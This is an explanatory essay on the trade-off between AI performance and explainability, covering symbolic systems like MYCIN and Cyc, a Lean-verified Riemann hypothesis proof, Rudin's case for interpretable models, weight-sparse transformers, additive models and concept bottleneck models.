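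A symbolic system also needs its input in symbols. A person had to look through the microscope and tell MYCIN that the bacterium was a gram-negative rod, so MYCIN's trace stopped there with "You said so". Writing rules that turn an image into such a report is very hard, for the same reason that engineers can't list the features of a pedestrian. In a 2012 contest that allowed programs five guesses at what each photograph showed, the image network AlexNet failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs. The runner-up, which relied on image features designed by people, failed on 26.2 per cent.

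### Cyc, the longest test

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc to test whether adding more rules would cure the brittleness of small systems like MYCIN. The project aimed to write down common sense by hand, including facts as basic as that people who die stay dead. In 1986 Lenat estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and other statements and had taken more than 1,000 person-years, but it was still unfinished.

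Search also became a problem. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat wrote that general-purpose theorem proving was too slow, so the team built more than 1,000 specialised reasoning methods. Cyc could show its reasoning step by step, and companies used it, but its developers published few systematic tests, so its abilities are hard to judge. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but the programs that did learn from reading on a large scale were language models, which started with no hand-written common sense.

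### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and that search and learning make the best use of computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, built-in knowledge helped at first and later held progress back.

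The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that successful networks contain a good deal of human design. Many image networks are built to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, and they were trained on photographs that people had labelled. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected in *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* that data are scarce in many fields, where models with built-in knowledge of how the world works perform better.

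Both replies are reasonable, but they are arguments for designing better learning systems, not for writing millions of rules by hand. A better way to limit Sutton's argument is by the kind of task. All four of the essay's examples have a clear measure of success and either plentiful data or a simulator. A bank that has to apply a legal limit on repayments gains nothing by learning the limit from past cases, because legislators have already written it down. The lesson is also not an argument against symbolic methods in general, since search is one of the oldest of them.

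### A proof that computers can check and nobody can read

Symbolic reasoning can reach a very large scale when a machine writes the symbols. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, rather than in a conventional paper.

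The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
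4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks the steps?

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also found no errors. Only the first of Buzzard's questions requires a person's mathematical judgement, and that person has to read the statement but not the proof.

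At a minute per line and 40 hours a week, reading the proof would take more than 130 years. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A 76,000-line version, which Rubinstein has also checked, would take about 32 weeks at the same rate, but a person could read every line without grasping the argument. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

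Mathematicians can therefore be as sure of the result as of almost any theorem, although no one yet understands why it is true. People often expect explicit reasoning to provide both certainty and understanding. Readability does not guarantee correctness either. Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, in which readers using AI models reported problems within hours.

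The Lean code is still easier to inspect than a network's weights. Anyone can pick a step and see exactly what it states and which earlier results it uses, much as a doctor could with MYCIN's HOW command. Nothing similar is possible for a single weight. But inspecting individual steps doesn't give a person an overview of millions of them. The same is true of the rules in a very large rule base.

### Whether language models remove the bottleneck

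If AI can write 17 million lines of formal reasoning, it might also write the rules that experts found so hard to state. Its results in mathematics are impressive. According to a timeline on the Lean website, a system called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It wrote out its results fully in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, published three results with Lean proofs at the same time but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

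The Lean website also describes Tau Ceti, a project to build a reusable library of formal mathematics. People decide what it should cover, AI writes and reviews the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. AI has sped up conventional programming too, including work on the verifier Vibecheck, and it now writes proofs about software.

In all these cases, the computer can test what the AI has written, or people can compare it with known answers. But no kernel can check whether tetracycline discolours children's teeth. A language model could propose that rule, the reason for it and thousands of other rules within hours, sparing experts much of the writing. The experts would still have to judge whether each rule and the reason given for it are correct, whether the rules conflict, and which cases are missing. For a system the size of XCON, they would have to review thousands of rules, and then about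 half of them again every year.

Better rule-writing doesn't solve the problem of perception either. A successor to MYCIN would still need a person or a neural network to identify a gram-negative rod on the slide. If a network did this, the trace would show every step of the reasoning except how the network had recognised the bacterium.

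## Whether better performance costs explainability

A hospital that used a neural network to read MYCIN's slides would accept an opaque component in return for better recognition. Many people think this trade-off always holds, so that the better a model performs, the harder it is to explain. According to INSEAD Knowledge, many organisations invest in algorithms they can't explain because they assume these are inherently better than simpler ones.

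### A chart without data

The best-known picture of the trade-off is a chart from DARPA, the American military's research agency. It appeared in a 2016 announcement of funding for research on explainable AI. The chart showed deep learning with the best performance and the worst explainability, decision trees with the reverse, and other methods in between. Many papers and talks have since copied it. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had a scale.

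Real measurements could mislead too. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network and conclude that readable models are less accurate. Researchers can also manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse. A chart based on one fixed dataset leaves out much of data scientists' work, which is to study the results, correct the data and try again.

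### What the claim says exactly

Let F be all the models a developer could use, and let I be those that people can read. Let L(f) be the average error of model f over everyone it might be used on. Every model in I is also in F, so:

lowest L(f) in I ≥ lowest L(f) in F

By definition, the best readable model can't beat the best model of any kind, but the gap between them may be large, small or zero. The comparison is also between the best possible models, which developers could be sure of finding only with unlimited data and computing power.

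Suppose 80 per cent of a bank's borrowers repay, and nothing in their applications helps to predict which ones. A one-line model that predicts everyone will repay is then right 80 per cent of the time, and no network can be more accurate.

Now suppose the bank has records of only 1,000 borrowers, one from each of 1,000 postcodes. A flexible model could memorise them all and predict default in the 200 postcodes where the one past borrower defaulted. It would be right about every past borrower but only 68 per cent of new applicants. That is the average of 80 per cent accuracy in 800 postcodes and 20 per cent in the other 200. The one-line model would beat it by 12 points. With thousands of borrowers from each postcode, the flexible model would learn to predict repayment everywhere, and the two would tie.

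Developers can limit memorising, so a gap this large is unusual. But as in this example, a restriction that keeps a model readable can also stop it from learning chance patterns in the data.

Explainability can also improve performance when the data are faulty. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. Without changing the data, switching algorithms made a difference of at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were small and used meaningful features.

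This benefit depends on somebody noticing the errors. In the experiment with New York apartment prices, people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes. Rudin is therefore too confident in saying that, with an interpretable model, the fault in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network would never have gone unnoticed.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin does not deny that a trade-off can occur, but calls it a myth that one *necessarily* does. The argument has four steps:

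1. When data come in a table with meaningful columns, very different algorithms perform about equally well.
2. Such similar results suggest that many different models are nearly as good as the best one.
3. A large collection of good models probably includes a readable one.
4. Developers can find it with reasonable effort.

Credit data provide the best-known evidence for the first step. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released the records of 10,459 people with credit lines secured on their homes. It asked contestants to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments, and to explain the predictions. The organisers expected entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes how Rudin's team instead built a readable model, making use of the clear meaning of each of the 23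 features. The model adds up points within groups of related features, then combines the groups. The model won one of the contest's prizes.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compares this model with others on the same data. The figures below are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over ten test sets.

| Model | Original features | Prepared features |
|---|---|---|
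| Readable additive model | – | 73.8 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Best neural network | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Single decision tree | 70.2 | 71.2 |

The readable model's lead means little, because its accuracy varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two columns is larger than the differences among the top models. The researchers prepared the features by turning each number into a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a score was below 64. This raised the accuracy of both logistic regression and the best network by about 3 points. Rudin's first step therefore seems right for these data, provided that someone prepares them well.

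Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion from the same dataset in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*. They wrote that their best network outperformed the additive model because it was right 74.75 per cent of the time, compared with 74.12 per cent. But each figure had a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the gap. In both comparisons, the researchers' own model came first by about 0.6 points. Rudin warns that researchers tend to put more work into tuning their own method than rival methods, which could explain much of the disagreement.

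Davis and colleagues also tested much simpler models, which were less accurate. A shallow decision tree scored 72.28 per cent. A single rule, which rejected anyone whose "external risk estimate" was below 72, scored 70.71 per cent. This rule scored 4 points lower than the network, a difference of about 420 of the 10,459 borrowers. Davis and colleagues argue that even small improvements matter in a market as large as American home lending.

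The single rule may not count as readable, because it relies on the external risk estimate, a condensed credit score calculated by somebody else. A borrower could read the whole model and still not know why they were refused. The additive model also uses this score as one of its inputs.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's other main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. The whole model is a list of rules:

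1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial risk score, which uses more than 130 factors. A short list may even do better in practice, because court staff make typing errors. If they got 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Defendants can also see the rules the list uses, including that it predicts arrest for any 19-year-old man.

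However, the comparison with COMPAS is a weak test of whether explainability reduces performance. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. The comparison is evidence that secrecy and 130 factors did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it does not test whether a neural network could do better. For that, Rudin relies on other studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

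### Why a good readable model may exist

The second and third steps rest on an idea from the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the *Rashomon set* as all the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold. If f* is the best model, L̂ is the error on the training data and ε is the tolerance, a model f belongs to the set when:

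L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f*) + ε

An example shows why the size of this set matters. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who earns less than some limit. The limit that best fits its records is 38,217, but the bank would prefer a round number of thousands. If every limit between 36,400 and 39,700 works almost as well, it can choose 37,000, 38,000 or 39,000. If only limits between 38,100 and 38,400 do, it can't use a round thousand. Any range at least 1,000 wide must contain one.

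In the general argument, the same reasoning applies to whole models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the Rashomon set as a region large enough to hold several balls, each containing the models within a certain distance of its centre. If simple models approximate the complex ones closely enough, every ball contains at least one simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) states assumptions that are enough to prove such a model exists before anyone has found it.

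Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that get similar scores. When many outcomes depend on chance, a complex model can capture little that a simple one misses. Credit data are probably like this, because a loan application can't show whether the borrower will lose their job next year.

The argument is sound, but it depends on simple models coming close to complex ones. Any income limit is close to a round thousand, but no short list of rules about single pixels comes close to a good image classifier, so even a large Rashomon set of image classifiers might not contain such a list. A mathematically simple model can also be hard to read. The 2025 paper's example of a simpler function is a polynomial of lower degree, which few borrowers could follow.

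Developers can't normally measure the Rashomon set of a complex model type directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a rule of thumb that if several very different types of model perform alike on the same data, the set is probably large. The FICO data pass this test. But the rule is based only on a correlation, and several methods could also perform alike because they all miss the same pattern.

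### The effort of finding it

A readable model is useful only if developers can find it. The program that produced the three rules, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. By setting λ, the developer states explicitly how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. Checking every possible list could take longer than the universe will last, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

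In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply to Rudin that whether the trade-off arises depends on the available resources, the domain and the risks. Rudin concedes part of this, noting that readable models often require harder computation and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations employ nobody trained to build them. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. If the data are clean and complete, a black box is much easier to build.

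Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This is persuasive for a court or a large bank, but less so for a small charity that has a week to build something useful. Rudin and Crook and colleagues may both be right about the same dataset, because Rudin is mainly concerned with whether a good readable model exists, and Crook and colleagues with whether a particular team has the resources to look for one.

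A black box can also help developers build a readable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) uses post-hoc explanation tools to identify the features that most affect a black box's predictions, then trains a readable model on those features alone. The method removed more than 80 per cent of the features without reducing accuracy. The explanations don't have to be perfectly faithful here, because developers can test the new model directly.

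Rudin proposes two rules that would make developers look for interpretable models. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This second rule would be useful whether or not interpretability generally reduces performance, because it would produce evidence for each case.

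### Comparisons across many datasets

One credit dataset can't show how often a trade-off occurs. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new generation of generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for data in tables. They judged interpretability by examining the graphs the models produce.

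*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 16 interpretable methods, 216 real datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. It includes no black boxes, so it can't measure a trade-off directly, but it helps explain why other studies disagree. When the task was to predict a number, some readable methods consistently outperformed others, with explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) performing best. A researcher who compared a network only with ordinary linear regression would therefore overstate the performance lost by choosing a readable model.

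When the task was to sort cases into two classes, as with loans, no method consistently performed best, which is roughly what Rudin's first step would predict. The study also found that methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". On these tasks, readable models may need more computing time even when they are no less accurate.

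The studies also differ in what they accept as interpretable:

| Comparison | What counts as interpretable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* | Additive model with features in meaningful groups | Readable model 0.6 points ahead of the best black box |
| Davis and colleagues | The same model, a shallow tree, or one rule | Network ahead by 0.6, 2.5 and 4.0 points |
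| Kruschel and colleagues | Additive models whose graphs the researchers examined | No strict trade-off |
| *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* | Models of a recognised type, with few terms or small trees | No black boxes compared |

The stricter the definition of interpretability, the more performance tends to drop. A major obstacle to research on this trade-off, according to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), is that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify.

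None of these definitions involves asking borrowers or loan officers what they understand. Both sides of the dispute usually assume that trees and linear models are explainable and that networks are not. Yet in the apartment-price experiment, people understood a linear model with two features better than one with eight. The statistician who built a large additive model may understand it when an applicant refused a loan because of it does not. In that case, a bank that gave up accuracy to use the model would get little in return.

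### Images

Rudin's first step doesn't apply to images and sound. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, and Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters in these fields. In the 2012 contest, for example, AlexNet easily beat the best program that used features designed by people. A network for images has to construct its own features, which are the hardest part of it to interpret.

Rudin still believes that image networks can become more readable without losing accuracy, and makes this claim for computer vision in general in slides published by the Philadelphia Fed. One design classifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of its training photographs. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But only the last step of its computation is readable. People can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's,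 but not how it calculated their similarity.

### A language model with most of its weights removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each neuron exchanges information with only a few others and people have fewer paths to trace.

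The models are transformers, the design behind most language models, in which "attention" steps carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers trained them on Python code as follows:

1. They started with an ordinary network, in which any weight could have any value.
2. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every layer's tables of weights and set the rest to zero.
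3. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. The circuit had to perform as well as a model that always assigns a probability of about 86 per cent to the right answer.

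One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A programmer might write much the same procedure by hand.

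Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the open brackets over all the tokens so far instead of counting them, and from this the researchers predicted a fault. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one open bracket over 10 tokens. A long nested list should therefore look like a simple one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for, in models other than the one it described, and few explanations of a network have passed such a demanding test.

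### What the sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted text equally well. At any level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, which is evidence that the model used the circuit.

To measure the trade-off, the researchers plotted each model's prediction error against the average number of connections in its circuits. When they set more weights to zero in a network of fixed size, the circuits became smaller but the predictions became worse. The plot had the same general shape as DARPA's chart, but it was based on data. When they made the network larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, the circuits shrank and the predictions improved. A larger network gives training more freedom to choose which connections to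 keep, and leaves fewer of them at each neuron.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, for both training and use, than ordinary models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for solid blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and that nobody will be able to train a leading model this way.

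Size is another limit. The researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large language models have billions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes both the size limit and the cost as unresolved.

The tasks were also very simple, and even the best circuits do not explain a whole model. The quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The corresponding components for the bracket task have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing what task to look for. They also acknowledge that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness.

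Developers might also use the method to explain an ordinary model instead of replacing it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of each into that of the other. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. These preliminary results suggest that developers might one day study a sparse copy while keeping the performance of the original.

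### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether each weight that remains in a sparse model can be understood on its own. They removed a single weight, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

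They then tested the rule by putting the weight back only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 8 of them, and restoring it everywhere else removes only 1, the rule explains most of the weight's effect. A rule passed if restoring the weight where it applied removed at least 75 per cent of the added error, restoring the weight everywhere else removed no more than 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The researchers repeated the test on ten fresh samples to exclude lucky results.

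| Model | Weights that passed on one fresh sample | Weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design, same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Reliable rules were about six times as common in the sparse model, but about nine in ten of its nonzero weights still had none. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the method missed, since the rules could describe only nearby words and not, for instance, whether a passage refers to a person. Even a successful rule is only a partial explanation, because it describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a warning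 by Drori, who trained the two story models, that circuits in sparse models may be interpretable yet unfaithful.

Developers might not have to choose between performance and explainability if, as Cammarata argues, the neurons of ordinary models are more readable than researchers used to think. But it is easier to understand what each neuron responds to than how the neurons work together. In the two ordinary models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, almost no individual connections had a reliable description.

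## Models designed to be readable

Before training, developers can restrict a model to a form that people can follow, rather than trying to read a finished network. The model still learns from data, but only within that form. For tabular data, the best-developed form is the additive model, such as the one Rudin's team built for credit data.

### One curve for each feature

An additive model has a separate curve for each feature. To make a prediction, a program reads one value off each curve and adds them up. Many versions also include terms for a few pairs of features:

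score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. People can read the grid as a heat map. Logistic regression allows only a straight line for each feature, but the curves fᵢ can take any shape.

Explainable boosting machines build the curves from small decision trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that the program fits a small tree to one feature, calculates the remaining error, and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. Each tree changes the model only slightly, so the order of the features hardly matters. The program can then add pairs of features that reduce the remaining error.

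In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model on 9,847 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and tested it on another 4,352. The model's score converts to a probability of death by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−score). The table shows the calculation for a patient aged 86 with a fever above 41.5°C, assuming every other term is zero.

| Term | Score added | Total | Risk of death |
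|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30.0% |

For a patient under 50, whose age term is −0.27, the same fever raises the risk from 7.8 to 18.7 per cent. The fever adds one point to each patient's score, but it adds 16 percentage points to the older patient's risk and 11 to the younger patient's. Someone without statistical training could easily misread the scores as percentages.

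In an additive loan model, an applicant could also look at the income curve to see whether earning more would lower the predicted risk, which SHAP scores could not show. The curve alone would not be enough if income also appeared in one of the pairs.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from an American project in the mid-1990s to identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and used logistic regression instead.

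Their reason was the misleading asthma pattern that Lipton describes. Another program had learned it from the project's data as an explicit rule. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which made asthma appear to lower the risk of death. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned this pattern too. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained.

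Two decades later, the additive model showed that they had been right to worry. It contained the asthma pattern, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana says in a conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The rule-learning program had produced no rules about either, so nobody could have found these patterns by reading its rules.

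An expert can easily correct the additive model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The other graphs stay the same, whereas an edit to a neural network can have effects far from its target. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions.

Deciding what the new graph should look like is harder. The data contain little information about what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care, so the expert has to rely on medical knowledge. Deleting only the asthma graph would leave the graph for chronic lung disease in place, and that graph may be misleading for the same reason.

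Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original is a good model for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

The graphs also revealed problems in the data. The heart rate graph showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the data had no recorded values in that range because the hospitals had entered normal heart rates as zero.

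The model lost little accuracy by being readable. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they probably matched the additive model or did slightly better. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a score of 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.8432 for a neural network.

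### When there are too many curves

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That is too many terms for anyone to check, so the researchers suggest showing the ones that contribute most to each patient's score.

For one patient, the model predicted a 93 per cent chance of returning. The score was about 4.95 above the baseline, but the six largest terms contributed only 1.49 of that, or 30 per cent. Four of the six count hospital stays over different periods. A doctor reading this list would learn that the patient had often been in hospital, but not where most of the score came from.

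Pairs cause another difficulty. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that a model with pairs can be split into terms in more than one way. The loan network used earlier to illustrate SHAP is a simple example. An additive model could reproduce its four predictions (5 per cent with neither problem, 25 with only a high repayment, 15 with only a missed payment and 55 with both) in two ways:

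- A high repayment adds 20 points, a missed payment adds 10, and having both adds another 20.
- A high repayment adds 40 points, a missed payment adds 10, and a high repayment without a missed payment subtracts 20.

The two versions make the same predictions, but a borrower who looked only at the term for high repayments would see 20 in one and 40 in the other. Developers can choose one version by convention, but a borrower would need to know the convention to interpret the number.

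Researchers are still working out how complex the terms should be. *BAM* (2026) restricts each pair to a simple formula and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) adds interactions among three or more features, which the usual search for pairs misses. These improve predictions, but a single heat map cannot show a term with three features.

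A certifier can check an additive model much more easily than a neural network. If the model has no pairwise terms, its highest possible score is the sum of the highest points on its curves, so finding it takes no verifier. If risk must never fall as blood pressure drops, anyone can check that on the curve. But the curves don't explain the patterns in the data, so someone with medical knowledge still had to recognise that the asthma graph was dangerous.

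### Named concepts between the image and the decision

Additive models need features that mean something to people, and single pixels don't. A concept bottleneck model therefore places a layer of named concepts between the image and the decision. For chest X-rays, the concepts might include "cloudy patch in the lung" and "fluid around the lung". A neural network estimates from the image how likely each concept is to be present, and a second, usually simple, model calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone.

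Every training image needs a label for each concept as well as for the diagnosis. Developers can train both parts together by minimising this sum:

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the concepts

A larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right.

Suppose the second part uses the formula −2 + 3 × (cloudy patch) + 1 × (fluid), and converts the score to a probability as before. The network estimates 0.9 for a cloudy patch and 0.1 for fluid, which gives a score of 0.8 and a 69 per cent probability of pneumonia. A radiologist sees that the supposed patch is a fold of clothing and changes 0.9 to 0. The score drops to −1.9 and the probability to 13 per cent.

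This correction takes seconds and requires no retraining, but it applies only to this X-ray, so the network may make the same mistake with the next patient. Still, a radiologist can check a named concept against the image more easily than they can make the whole diagnosis. In the maze experiment, explanations helped people catch errors when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task.

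Mumuni and Mumuni warn that the restriction can also reduce accuracy. If a diagnosis depends on something missing from the list of concepts, the second part presumably has no access to it.

In practice the second part may still receive other information about the image, through a problem called leakage. A concept estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the named concept. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH ones, so a network trained on both could learn to give cloudy patches 0.95 at Mount Sinai and 0.75 at NIH. A test that counts anything above 0.5 as "present" would count both values as correct. But the second part could use the difference to identify the hospital, which is the same shortcut that the original pneumonia network used.

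Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. If a radiologist changed 0.75 to 1 because the patch was clearly there, they would unknowingly give the second part a value that indicates the X-ray came from Mount Sinai. Developers can round each estimate to 0 or 1, which removes the information in the decimals but may lower accuracy. With many concepts, the pattern of zeros and ones could still identify the hospital. Developers can test for leakage directly by training another model to guess the hospital from the concept estimates and comparing its accuracy with that of a model given the true concept labels.

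### Concepts in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, put a concept bottleneck into a real vehicle. The researchers, from MIT and the driverless-taxi company Motional, started with an existing neural network that plans the car's path:

1. Perception software turns the sensor data into a description of the objects around the car.
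2. The planner generates 146 possible paths.
3. It turns each path, together with the scene, into a list of numbers.
4. A final layer scores each path by how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

Their system, CW-Net, replaces only the final layer. A new component converts the numbers for each path into scores for eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new final layer then ranks the paths using these scores alone. During training, the researchers left the rest of the planner unchanged and gave equal weight to matching the concept labels and to choosing the same path as the original planner.

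In simulations, CW-Net's driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent on every measure. This is good evidence that the concept layer did little to reduce performance, although the planner was experimental and had clear weaknesses. When it started from a standstill, it avoided collisions in only 81 per cent of simulations.

CW-Net's concept detection was much less accurate. On average, when it detected a concept, it was right only 23 per cent of the time. It recognised slow driving well but was almost useless at detecting cyclists.

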